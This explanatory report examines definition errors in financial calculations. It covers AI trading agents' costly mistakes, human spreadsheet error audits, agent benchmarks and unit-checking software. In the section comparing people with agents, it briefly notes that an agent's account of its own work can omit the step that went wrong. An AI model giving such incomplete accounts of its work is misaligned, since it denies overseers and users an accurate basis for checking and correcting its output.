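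Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after mispricing another asset, so weak price checks probably mattered at least as much as the use of AI. Smaller pricing errors can do more damage. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the lending platform Aave priced one token just 2.85% too low, triggering about $26 million in liquidations. It mentions no AI involvement. A check that catches a price of $1.12 could easily miss a 2.85% error.

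### An agent that gave away its holdings

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent he had created, $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Other people created a crypto token named after the agent, and the agent came to hold about 5% of the supply. A few days later, a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, worth about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent 52.4 million of the tokens named after it.

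The agent posted that it had tried to send four dollars and "accidentally sent him my entire holdings", as quoted by ForkLog. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* valued the tokens at about $250,000 on paper, though the recipient could reportedly sell them for only about $40,000. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) put the value at $441,000.

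Pash blamed a session reset that erased the agent's memory of what it owned, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. The agent then mistook everything in its wallet for tokens it had just bought. On this account, it made a definition error. The amount to send was a purchase:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

The agent used the balance after the purchase, as if it had previously owned nothing. This resembles the mistake of the seven MBABench-2.0 agents that reported total share capital when asked for newly issued shares.

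Other published explanations differ. Finance Magnates reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000, which would be a scaling error. This explanation is also plausible, because the smaller amount was worth about $250, close to the value of 4 SOL. But both explanations can be true only if the agent's entire holdings happened to be about 1,000 times the intended gift, with the same leading digits. MolTrust, which sells security services for agents, says the code confused the recipient's address with the amount. Pash published a retrospective, according to HODL FM, but outsiders can't test any of these explanations without the agent's logs.

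The transfer was worth $250,000, more than 800 times the $300 requested, so comparing its dollar value with the request would have stopped it. A limit on the size of a single payment would also have worked. Neither check requires knowing why the agent chose the amount.

### Win rates that hid losses

Some owners of trading bots misjudge them by watching how often they win. The average profit per trade also depends on the amounts:

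average profit = W × average win − (1 − W) × average loss

Here W is the share of trades won. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even win rate, which is the average loss divided by the sum of the average win and the average loss.

*Our Trading Bot Rewrites Its Own Rules* (Wilson, 2026) describes a bot that won five of its six bets on the prediction market Polymarket. The five wins earned $12.78 in total, and the sixth bet, on hockey, lost $100. Wilson calls the system a "paper trader", so the money may have been simulated. Boggan (2026) published 138 trades in *Prediction Market Bot Postmortem*, all by a bot that bet real money on temperatures through the exchange Kalshi.

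| Bot | Win rate | Average win | Average loss | Break-even win rate | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 83% | $2.56 | $100 | 97.5% | −$87 |
| Boggan | 54.3% | $3.32 | $6.46 | 66% | about −$157 |

Neither report shows that an agent entered a wrong quantity into a formula. The win rates are correct, but they don't measure whether the bot makes money. A reviewer can find the problem just by comparing them with the break-even rate. This is even easier on a prediction market, because a contract's break-even win rate is its price. A contract that costs 95 cents and pays $1 has to win 95% of the time to break even, before fees.

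Wilson blamed the size of the losing bet and cut the maximum from $100 to about $45. But the strategy bought contracts priced at about 95 cents or more. If it wins 83% of the time at that price, it loses money at any stake, and the Kelly fraction is zero. If it wins 97% of the time, the Kelly fraction is (0.97 − 0.95)/0.05, or 40%, and a $100 bet was only about 10% of the roughly $1,000 balance. Six bets are too few to tell which win rate is right, because a strategy that wins 97% of the time would still lose at least one bet in six about 17% of the time.

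Boggan's diagnosis has more evidence behind it, but it took several attempts. Earlier audits relied on three columns of the trade record that a bug had left empty or wrong, and mistakenly concluded that the bot's combination of 31 weather forecasts had stopped working. One of those audits led to an unnecessary fix. Boggan eventually blamed the choice of market, because the bot bet against temperatures landing in narrow ranges and the forecasts were not precise enough to beat the price.

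The same pattern appears in currency trading. Kimi, who runs four small bots, some of them based on language models, reported a day on which they won 53.3% of their trades but lost 1,445 yen. Over five days, they lost a total of 3,490 yen.

### What case reports leave out

These cases can't show how often agents misuse a quantity, because nobody counts the calculations that went right. Success stories have the same problem. Bloomberg's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) opens with a bot that avoided an estimated $10,000 loss by not chasing a rising share price. That one decision, like Wilson's one lost hockey bet, shows little about how a bot usually performs.

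Even large collections of spreadsheet failures don't show how many came from misdefined quantities. Thorne and Collins classified 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 and attributed 35 to errors in formulas or logic, but that category also includes omitted cells, double counting and mistaken assumptions. The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people search. The original archive accumulated 101 cases in about 29 years, while a more structured search added 28 from roughly the last two. That is about four times as many per year, and better searching could explain much of the increase.

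Researchers disagree about whether published cases are more or less serious than usual. Thorne and Collins point out that their collection misses quiet errors, near-misses and losses that nobody traced to a spreadsheet, leaving mostly severe cases. *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (2007) argues that firms let only their smallest and least embarrassing mistakes become public. In the study's 23 interviews, two people volunteered that recent spreadsheet errors had contributed to events involving "many tens of millions of pounds". Both views could be right, since journalists look for large losses and firms try to hide them.

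Where the money moves probably also affects whether anyone notices an AI agent's error. Anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, and liquidators made Moonwell's mistake obvious within minutes. An agent that used a closing balance instead of an average in a company's internal budget would leave no public trace.

Published case reports favour errors that produce absurd numbers. Suppose agents make 10 errors that change a result a thousandfold and 100 that change it by 5%. If people discover and publish 90% of the large errors but only 5% of the small ones, the public record will contain nine large errors and five small ones. A reader would conclude that absurd numbers are the main danger, although the small errors were ten times as common.

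## Research on errors in spreadsheets made by people

Research on spreadsheets built by people provides error rates, which case reports cannot. Since the 1980s, auditors have checked workbooks that organisations use, and researchers have watched people build and inspect small spreadsheets in laboratories. The better-documented audits found errors in about 1% of formula cells, enough that most large workbooks contain at least one. In the laboratory, people make mistakes in about 4% of the cells they build and find about 60% of the errors planted in spreadsheets they inspect. Neither kind of study measures definition errors separately, and inspectors often miss them.

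### Audits of workbooks in use

The most widely quoted figures come from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines six sets of audits and reports errors in 94% of 85 workbooks. An earlier version of this collection of audits also gave an average error rate of 5.2% of cells, which *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) repeated.

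The 5.2% is too high. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, went back to the five studies behind it:

| Auditors | Workbooks | How they checked | Cells with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | Three people studied one cell per column, then checked the rest of each row for consistency | 1.2% |
| Lukasik | 2 | Rebuilt the model in other software | 2.2% |
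| Butler | 7 | Followed the chain of cells from the inputs to the result and checked 14 high-risk types of cell | 0.4% |
| Clermont and colleagues | 3 | Made spot checks, then examined cells highlighted by software | 3.0% |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | Reviewed first drafts of project finance models | 6.9% |

Lawrence and Lee supplied 30 of the 43 workbooks. Their 6.9% is the share of formulas that auditors queried in a first draft, before an average of six revisions, so it is not an error rate. The other 13 workbooks average 1.3%, but that figure also counts poor practice. Of the 1,832 cells that Clermont and colleagues counted, only 241 were quantitative errors, or 0.4% of all cells. Using that 0.4% lowers the average for the 13 workbooks to 0.7%.

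The 94% is sturdier. It also includes Lawrence and Lee's drafts, but leaving them out lowers it only to about 91%.

Estimates of serious errors vary more, because auditors define them differently. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) describes two commercial audits that each found serious errors in 91% of workbooks. Coopers and Lybrand, which audited 23 workbooks, counted an error only if it changed a bottom-line value by at least 5%. KPMG, which audited 22, counted an error only if it would matter to a decision maker. But two heads of British auditing practices told Panko that only about 5% of workbooks had "show stopper" errors. An early audit of 273 British tax returns found errors that increased the tax due in 10.7% of them.

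Powell and his colleagues also ran their own audits, which are the best documented. In 50 workbooks, they found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. They had no access to the developers and sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

Powell, Lawson and Baker fixed this in a second audit, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), presented to the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Five organisations each found five volunteers, who each supplied a workbook they had built and understood well. Two researchers independently checked every unique formula and most copied ones, then discussed their 381 queries with the volunteers. Of these queries, 117 (31%) turned out to be errors. If the same share of Lawrence and Lee's queries were errors, their 6.9% would fall to about 2.1%.

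Most of the 117 errors had little or no effect. Correcting 47 of them changed no number, often because the wrong cell contained the same value as the right one. Correcting another 19 changed a result by at least 10%, and four of those changed it by more than 100%. The largest error in dollars was about $110 million. Nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors, five had only errors that didn't affect results, and 11 had at least one that changed a result.

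One sentence in the paper gives the number of errors as 177, but its table adds up to 117. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) repeats the misprint and says that 79 errors had an effect, but the table gives 70.

These audits may have missed errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that inspectors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each of the first 50 workbooks. If they found 60% of the errors, a measured rate of 0.9% would mean a true rate of 1.5%. The audited workbooks may also be unrepresentative. Volunteers who choose a workbook they understand well may choose a better one than average, while *Correctness is not enough* (2008) warns that other audits may favour workbooks already suspected of errors.

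### From a rate per formula to a rate per workbook

Small error rates compound over a person's formulas just as they do over an agent's choices. If each unique formula has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among n unique formulas is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 500 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
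| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | Almost 100% |

This calculation assumes that every formula is equally likely to be wrong and that errors occur independently. Copied formulas violate the second assumption because they can repeat the same mistake. In the 50-workbook audit, a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. Suppose workbooks have 1,000 formula cells each, and 1% of the cells are wrong on average. If errors in the cells were independent, a workbook would almost certainly contain at least one. But ten wrong cells amount to about one mistake, and if mistakes occur at random with an average of one per workbook, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. The calculation should therefore count unique formulas rather than cells.

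Errors also cluster in particular workbooks. Two of the 25 workbooks in the second audit contained 66 of the 117 errors, while nine had none, including all five from a small consulting firm. At an average of 4.7 errors per workbook, each would have had less than a 1% chance of having none if errors had fallen at random on workbooks of equal size. Differences in size explain some of the clustering, but a single average rate still exaggerates how many workbooks contain an error.

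### How often people make mistakes while building

Panko also collected 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained errors. In three experiments, people made mistakes in 11% to 21% of cells while typing, but corrected most of them.

People make more errors on tasks that expose particular weaknesses of spreadsheet software. *Kale* (2026), which introduces an alternative spreadsheet system, tested people in Google Sheets on tasks designed around five such weaknesses. Between 30% and 83% of participants made the expected error for four of the weaknesses, and nobody did for the fifth. The paper calls the high rates "orders of magnitude" larger than 3.9%, but it compares the share of people who made an error with the share of cells that contain one. At 3.9% per cell, 55% of people who each fill 20 cells will make at least one error.

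Panko's Wall Task gives a clearer view of the mistakes themselves, because Panko designed it to require very little knowledge of any field. A builder has to price a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, and benefits add 20% to wages. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot, and the contractor adds a profit of 30% to the cost. The correct bid is

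(2 × 3 × 8 × 10 × 1.2 + 240 × 3) × 1.3 = $1,684.80

*Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) reports that 38% of participants made errors on this task, although they had a background in information systems. Many left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day. Counting one crew member instead of two gives a bid of $1,310.40, which is 22% too low.

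People also underestimate their mistakes. In one of Panko's experiments, participants' answers implied that about 18% of the spreadsheets they built contained an error, but 81% did. In an earlier study, Nardi and Miller concluded that users routinely find errors before the errors do harm, but they based this on what users said about their own work rather than on checks of the spreadsheets.

### What inspectors find

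People are much better at writing formulas than at finding wrong ones. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people write formulas with 95% to 98% accuracy, but that individual inspectors find only 50% to 60% of seeded errors. Accountants did slightly better than business students in one experiment. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

Groups find more spreadsheet errors than people working alone. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how many they had found. They then met in groups of three, which reported 83%. The groups found no new errors when they met but only combined what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had spotted. Bishop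 and McDaid's *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) got a similar result without meetings. It pooled the corrections of every possible set of three students, and each set corrected 81% of the errors on average.

If three inspectors each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95% of the errors on average (1 − 0.37³). Real groups of three find fewer because their members tend to miss the same errors. For example, suppose three quarters of the errors are easy, the rest are difficult, and each inspector has an 80% chance of finding any easy error but only a 10% chance of finding any difficult one. On average, one inspector then finds 62.5% of all the errors and three find 81%, close to the experimental results. The three together still miss 73% of the difficult errors.

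In real inspections, some spreadsheet errors are harder to find than others. In an experiment by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Each of the three hardest was found by fewer than 10% of them, and the easiest by fewer than 60%.

### Slips, logic errors and omissions

Panko and Halverson's classification, the most widely used in these experiments, divides errors that make a number wrong into three types. A mechanical error is a slip such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. A logic error is choosing the wrong method or writing a formula that doesn't carry out the right one. An omission is leaving out something the model needs.

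The proportions of different error types depend on the task. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, 45% of errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. On the Wall Task, 44% were logic errors, 3% were mechanical and 53% were omissions.

People catch slips far more often than the other types. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, draws on a study by Allwood of students solving mathematical problems. They made 327 errors and caught some of them as they worked:

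| Type of error | Share of errors made | Share caught | Share of errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as a miscalculation | About 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Wrong method or other mathematical thinking | About 25% | 48% for methods, 25% for the rest | 40% |
| Skipped step | 9% | None | 29% |

Slips were the most common errors the students made while working, but a minority of the errors left in their answers. In Panko's inspection experiment with seeded errors, people also detected omissions much less often than mechanical and logic errors.

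Teo and Tan asked 70 people to change the assumptions in spreadsheets they had just built. While making the changes, the participants corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their logic errors and omissions, but they also made many new errors of all three types.

### Where definition errors fall

These classifications sort errors by cause, so a definition error can belong to any of the three types. Suppose a return on equity requires the average balance, but the cell divides profit by the closing balance. The builder may have thought the closing balance was correct (a logic error), meant to select the average but clicked on the wrong cell (a mechanical error), or forgotten to include the opening balance (an omission). The formula is the same in all three cases. Likewise, a reviewer can't tell from the division in JPMorgan's spreadsheet whether its builder misunderstood the definition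 or forgot to halve the sum.

Definition errors that come from misunderstanding are the hardest to correct. In Panko and Halverson's terms, these are domain errors, which stem from a lack of knowledge about a field such as accounting. Many are also "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to prove even after someone points them out. In experiments, teams often ignored members who warned about such errors, and working in groups did little to reduce them.

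Checking one cell at a time tends to miss definition errors because the formula looks normal. "Profit margin" often means profit as a share of the selling price, and the standard formula for a price based on that margin is cost/(1 − margin). In the Wall Task, however, the 30% margin is defined as a share of cost. A builder who enters 30% in the standard formula bids 1,296/0.7, or $1,851.43, which is 10% too high. Entering the equivalent share of the price, 23.1%, gives the correct bid, so this is a definition error under the repair rule.

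An inspector who sees only the spreadsheet finds a cell labelled "profit margin", a value of 30% and a textbook formula that matches the label. The error becomes visible only when the inspector reads the contractor's instructions. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) notes that a formula based on the wrong method usually contains no sign of the problem. Testing with different inputs doesn't help unless the inspector has an independent source for the correct answers, which is rarely available for a new spreadsheet.

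In one of Galletta's experiments, inspectors who could see a spreadsheet's formulas found no more errors than those who could see only the numbers. Janvrin and Morrison taught people to plan their spreadsheets with diagrams, which reduced errors in links between worksheets but not conceptual errors.

The audits therefore do not show how often people make definition errors. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that auditing a spreadsheet cannot reveal errors in how the developer formulated the problem, and that these may be the most consequential. They also report that most developers quickly saw why a flagged formula was wrong and rarely lacked the necessary knowledge. Misunderstandings may be uncommon, or the auditors may have mostly found errors that are obvious once pointed out.

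Formal inspection partly addresses this problem. In the method Michael Fagan developed for software at IBM, the author first explains the requirements to the inspectors and goes through the code with them. The inspectors can catch a definition error at this stage if the author says which quantity a cell should contain, but not if they share the author's misunderstanding.

### Comparing people with agents

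In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) gave the Wall Task to Excel AI, a spreadsheet tool that ran on GPT-4o. In two conversations, it first produced the right bids but no working formulas. When the researchers accepted its offer to make the spreadsheet adjustable, it built a near-perfect model in one conversation. In the other, it built a file that Excel had to repair, in which some formulas were correct, some were wrong and some were missing.

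The 30% is labeled "profit margin" in the near-perfect model, but the formula correctly adds it to the cost. An inspector who trusted the label over the instructions might change the formula and introduce an error.

Two conversations are too few to estimate an error rate that could be compared with the 38% of people who made errors. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and the best current agents solve most of the easy tasks in MBABench-2.0, many of which are probably harder than the Wall Task.

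Comparing audits with agent benchmarks is misleading. In MBABench-2.0, the most accurate agent gave at least one wrong answer in 41% of workbooks of medium difficulty or above. This is close to the 44% of workbooks in the audit by Powell and colleagues that contained an error that changed a result, but the similarity is a coincidence. The benchmark compares new workbooks with reference answers, so it catches misread instructions. The auditors had no reference answers, and they examined finished workbooks that their developers had already had a chance to correct.

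The types of error are easier to compare, though the categories don't match exactly. Mechanical errors made up 23% of people's errors in Panko and Halverson's experiment, and errors in building the workbook caused 11% of agents' failures in MBABench-2.0. The strongest agents fail mainly by misreading instructions or choosing the wrong measure. People find these errors harder to detect than mechanical ones, so the 60% detection rate for seeded errors may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in agents' workbooks.

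Human inspectors should have the same limits when they check an agent's workbook, since a formula looks the same whoever wrote it. Powell and colleagues relied on developers to settle 381 queries, but an agent's account of its own work can leave out the step that went wrong, as with the Procter & Gamble ratio. The person who requested the workbook is a better authority than the agent on what each quantity should mean.

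Agents' errors may also cluster differently from people's. Some human developers and organisations make far fewer errors than others, so a reviewer can learn something from who built a workbook. A company that uses one agent for all its workbooks may find the same mistaken definition in every one. The formula for the chance of at least one error can still describe a single workbook, but treating the workbooks as independent would then greatly underestimate the chance that they are all wrong in the same way. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of adopting a wrong definition and reuses its choice in ten workbooks, all ten will be wrong 5% of the time, whereas they would almost never all be wrong if the agent chose separately for each.

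## What unit and dimension checking can and cannot catch

Reviewers tend to miss definition errors because the formula looks normal. Software can catch some of these errors by tracking what each number measures and rejecting formulas that combine incompatible units. This check would catch an agent using an annual interest rate with a count of months, but not one using gross odds in place of net odds, because both are ratios without units. Most of the definition errors described so far are like the odds error, so the check would miss them.

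### The rule

A dimension is the kind of quantity a number measures, such as money, time or money per share. A unit is a scale for measuring that quantity, such as dollars or years. Adding, subtracting or comparing two numbers makes sense only if they have the same dimension and unit. Multiplication and division combine dimensions, so a price of $20 per share times 5 million shares gives $100 million. An exponent must be a pure number, with no dimension.

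*Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes a compiler (software that turns source code into a runnable program) that checks dimensions. In the paper's physics example, a program subtracts mass times acceleration from a force, and the compiler accepts this because both terms are forces. If the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the compiler rejects the line before the program runs.

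Compilers do this through types, which are labels that determine what a program may do with a value. Most languages give every decimal number the same type, whether it is a price or a duration. *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) shows how to extend types to include units, and Microsoft's programming language F# lets programmers do this. A programmer can write 55.0<miles/hour>, and the compiler works out the units of later calculations that use it. According to Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*, the compiler then discards the units, so they can't be checked against the data the program reads when it runs. If a file that used to contain thousands of dollars starts to contain millions, a program that labels the file's values as thousands will still compile.

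### Interest rates and missing periods

A discount rate has dimension 1/time, because 6% a year means 0.06 per year. The textbook formula for the present value of a payment C after n periods is

PV = C/(1 + r)ⁿ

Suppose a payment of $1,000 is due in 18 months and the rate is 6% a year. The correct exponent is 1.5, which gives $916.31. An agent that enters 18 gets $350.34.

Read strictly, the textbook formula breaks the rule even when the inputs are right, because it adds 1, a pure number, to a rate per year. It leaves out the length of the compounding period, Δ, which is one year here. The full version is

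PV = C/(1 + rΔ)^(t/Δ)

With t = 18 months, the exponent is 18 months divided by 1 year. This isn't a pure number until someone converts the months to years, so a program that tracks units rejects the calculation. A program that tracks only dimensions accepts it, since months and years both measure time. Neither program would catch the mistake if the agent entered 18 as a plain number, which is easy to do with the textbook formula.

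Physicists have the same trouble with quantities they set to one. Particle physicists often choose units in which the speed of light equals 1, then leave it out of their formulas. *CORSIKA 8* (2026) describes a C++ program that simulates particle cascades and checks dimensions at compile time. Strict checking rejects this shorthand, which *CORSIKA 8* calls inconvenient.

Accountants use a similar shorthand when they add a year's retained profit to the opening balance of equity. If profit is money per year, they should first multiply it by one year. Treating profit simply as money avoids this step, but the check then can't distinguish a balance from a change. The seven MBABench-2.0 agents that reported total share capital instead of newly issued shares would therefore pass the check.

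Keeping the time period in the units can reveal when a quarterly figure has been used as an annual one. Suppose a share costs $40 and earned $0.50 last quarter. Dividing the price by the earnings gives 80, which looks like a very high price-earnings ratio. With units, the result is 80 quarters, or 20 years, so the ratio based on annual earnings at the same pace is 20.

### Volatility and half powers

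If daily returns are independent, their variances add up, so the variance over 252 trading days is 252 times the daily variance. Volatility is the square root of the variance and therefore grows by √252. Volatility has dimension 1/√time, and a daily volatility of 1% becomes

1% × √252 = 15.9% a year

To annualize a daily volatility of 1%, an agent should multiply it by √252, which gives about 15.9%. An agent that multiplies by 252 instead gets 252%. A unit check can catch this error if 252 is labeled as trading days per year. Daily volatility is in 1/√day, so multiplying it by days/year gives √day/year, but annual volatility must be in 1/√year.

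Annualizing a 1% daily volatility with √365 instead of √252 gives 19.1%, about 20% too high. The result passes the unit check because 365 and 252 are both numbers of days per year. To catch the error, the program would need separate units for trading days and calendar days.

Some tools cannot represent volatility, which needs time to the power −1/2. The mathematician Deane Yang (2007) explained on a mailing list for C++ developers that volatility appears throughout finance, so Yang had written a units library that supports half powers. A Haskell library published on Hackage allows only whole-number powers because fractional ones "make little physical sense", but its users can work with variance instead, which has dimension 1/time. A daily variance of 0.0001 becomes 0.0252 a year, and the square root of 0.0252 is again 15.9%.

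### Finding units in a spreadsheet

F# programmers state their units, but most spreadsheet cells contain only a number, with the unit, if written down, in a heading. Researchers have tried asking users to add units to the cells and inferring the units automatically from the headings.

XeLda, a checker for Excel described by Antoniu, Steckler and colleagues in *Validating the Unit Correctness of Spreadsheet Programs*, takes the first approach. The user attaches a unit to each cell that contains a number. XeLda then calculates the units of the formulas and colours any cell that adds unlike units or conflicts with the user's label. Its developers tested it on 22 worksheets that accompany a book on scientific computing. XeLda flagged three, all correctly. In two of them, the book's contributor had labelled the units badly. Only the third had a faulty formula, which included one cell too many.

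Martin Erwig and Margaret Burnett instead built a system that treats a spreadsheet heading, such as "Apples", as a unit. *Visually Customizing Inference Rules About Apples and Oranges* (Burnett and Erwig, 2002) describes how users can change the system's rules. According to Antoniu and colleagues, Erwig and Burnett published no test of how well it finds errors. *A Type System for Statically Detecting Spreadsheet Errors* (Ahmad, Antoniu and colleagues, 2003) refined the approach by distinguishing two relationships between headings, "is-a" and "has-a", and its system found errors in published spreadsheets.

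UCheck reads spreadsheet headings automatically. Abraham and Erwig illustrate this in *How to Communicate Unit Error Messages in Spreadsheets?* with a table of fruit harvests. A number in the June row and the orange column counts oranges harvested in June. Adding May's apples, oranges and plums is valid because it gives May's total fruit harvest. But if the cell for July's apples refers to May's oranges, its number would have to count both July's apples and May's oranges, so UCheck reports an error. It can also detect when a total leaves out a month. The same checks could catch these errors in a financial model with a column for each quarter.

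UCheck uses only the positions of the headings and attaches no meaning to the words. Dimension inference, developed by Chambers and Erwig (2009), in *Automatic detection of dimension errors in spreadsheets*, interprets them. It works in four steps:

1. It matches each cell to its row and column headings.
2. It looks for words that indicate a dimension, such as "minutes" or "dollars".
3. It applies the rules for adding and multiplying, and uses each formula to fill in missing dimensions.
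4. If a dimension is still unknown, it chooses a common one that fits.

Their example is a phone plan with a base fee of $39. The formula for the monthly cost is

base fee + max(hours × 60 − free minutes, 0) × charge

Suppose a phone plan has a $39 base fee, includes 1,000 free minutes, and charges 10 cents for each further minute. A customer who talks for 25 hours owes 39 + (1,500 − 1,000) × 0.10, or $89. The heading "charge" could refer to money or electricity, but here it must be in dollars per minute, because the formula multiplies it by minutes and adds the result to a fee in dollars. If someone forgets to multiply the hours by 60, the formula computes 25 − 1,000, replaces the negative result with zero, and bills the customer $39. That bill looks plausible, but a unit check would catch the error because the formula subtracts minutes from hours.

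### How well the spreadsheet checkers worked

Chambers and Erwig tested dimension inference on 40 workbooks from EUSES, a research collection of 4,498 spreadsheets. Half came from its financial folder. Their 2010 paper, *Reasoning about Spreadsheets with Labels and Dimensions*, then compared several checkers on all 487 workbooks in the collection that had both formulas and recognisable dimensions.

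| Checker | Source of units | Tested on | Errors reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XeLda | User's labels | 22 worksheets | 3 worksheets flagged | 0 |
| Dimension inference, 2009 | Words in headings | 40 workbooks | 21 in 17 workbooks | 3 |
| Dimension inference, 2010 | Words in headings | 487 workbooks | 241 in 47 workbooks | 49 |
| UCheck | Positions of headings | 487 workbooks | 151 in 17 workbooks | 0 |
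| Combined analysis | Words and positions | 487 workbooks | 708 in 77 workbooks | 78 |

The counts from 2010 include repeats of the same problem. For instance, the 49 false alarms from dimension inference came from only seven separate misreadings.

Combining words and positions exposed errors that neither method found alone. In one example, a spreadsheet calculates how far each car can travel on a full tank. A Volkswagen with a 12-gallon tank drives 36 miles per gallon, so the answer should be 432 miles, but the formula uses the Toyota's 45 miles per gallon and gives 540. The dimensions are correct because gallons times miles per gallon is still miles, but the two numbers come from different rows. The same method could catch an agent that multiplies one company's share price by another company's number of shares, which is a wrong value rather than a definition error.

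False alarms mostly came from misread headings. A list of names included "Johnson, Samuel M", and the software took the M for metres. Another kind of false alarm would be more likely in finance. Dimension inference treats squared dollars as impossible, and two of the 18 real errors in the first test were of this kind. The rule would also flag some correct risk calculations, because the variance of a portfolio's dollar value is measured in squared dollars.

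The two tests of dimension inference also gave different estimates of how common dimension errors are, flagging 42.5% of workbooks in the smaller test but only 9.7% in the larger one. In the smaller test, the researchers corrected the matching of headings by hand in ten workbooks, which may explain part of the gap. Both percentages include workbooks with false alarms. Chambers and Erwig acknowledge that a conflict between a formula and its heading doesn't prove that the number is wrong, because the heading may be at fault.

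Nobody measured how many errors of other kinds the checkers missed, but they probably missed many, because the rule allows a formula to add or subtract any two cells with the same dimension. Money was the most common dimension in the collection. In an income statement where every cell is in dollars, a formula that adds or subtracts the wrong cell still passes the check.

### Why the Kelly mistake passes

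*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) points out that matching units are necessary for a valid equation but not sufficient. For example, omitting a factor of 4π leaves the units unchanged. The paper is about teaching physics, but finance has far more distinct quantities that share the same units. Gross and net odds are both pure numbers, as are 60 and 0.6 when they express the same probability. Opening, closing and average balances are all amounts of money.

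Even a better unit checker could not tell such quantities apart. Kennedy proved that a program with correct units behaves the same way whatever units its user chooses. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every amount of money by 100 and leaves every ratio of two amounts unchanged. Return on equity is therefore the same in dollars as in cents, whether the formula divides by average or closing equity. Both formulas pass a unit check because units only constrain how a result changes when its inputs are rescaled.

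The same is true of book value, which is the amount in a company's accounts, and market value, which is what investors would pay. Suppose a company has debt of $40 million, equity with a book value of $60 million and a market value of $160 million. Lenders require a return of 5% and shareholders 10%. The company's cost of capital is the average of these returns, weighted by the market values of debt and equity:

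(40/200) × 5% + (160/200) × 10% = 9%

Using the book value of equity gives weights of 40% and 60% and a cost of capital of 8% instead of the correct 9%. If the business produces $18 million a year forever, its value is 18/0.09, or $200 million, but the 8% rate gives 18/0.08, or $225 million. The valuation is 12.5% too high even though every term has the right dimension.

### Separate types for similar quantities

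A stronger remedy is to give quantities different types even when they share a dimension. For example, a program could define separate types for gross and net odds, and accept only net odds in its Kelly function. An agent that passes in gross odds then gets an error instead of a stake, and must call a conversion function that subtracts one.

Existing tools can make some distinctions that standard units do not. XeLda lets users invent any unit name, so "average dollars" and "closing dollars" could be separate units. In F#, programmers can use the FSharp.UMX project to add similar labels to non-numeric values, such as text (Microsoft, *Units of Measure*). A financial program might use these labels to keep share identifiers separate from bond identifiers.

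However, these labels don't follow ordinary arithmetic. If "net odds" were a unit, the second term of the Kelly formula, (1 − p)/b, would be in "1/net odds", and the program could not subtract it from p. The Kelly function therefore has to remove the label before it calculates. Similarly, averaging an opening and a closing balance means adding two quantities that the new types are meant to keep apart, so the programmer has to write an exception. Separate types help catch wrong inputs to a function, but someone still has to check the formula inside it.

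Labelling also takes work. Williams, Negreanu and colleagues, in *Understanding and Inferring Units in Spreadsheets*, counted how many cells a user would have to label with units for software to deduce all the others. In 1,936 workbooks from the energy company Enron, the median was 16 cells and the mean was 102. Using the currency and date formats already in the cells reduced these to 13 and 87. At five seconds per label, that is about one minute for the median and seven for the mean. Finer types would probably need more labels, because fewer cells would share one.

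Accuracy is a bigger problem than time. If a person or agent labels each cell correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 12% with 13 cells and 58% with 87.

Williams and colleagues also tried to fill in the labels automatically. Their more cautious method relied on explicit unit names, as in "Area (acres)". Of the labels it assigned, 91.1% were correct, but it found the correct unit for only 9.9% of the 1,130 cells that needed one. Adding guesses based on the meaning of nearby words raised that share to 14.5%, but only 49.7% of the labels were then correct. Labelling every cell as US dollars would have been correct for 24.8%. In a separate test on headings, the software classified "Average Life of Loan" as an amount of money and "National Gross Domestic Product" as a mass. The system is from 2020, and a current language model would probably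 classify both correctly.

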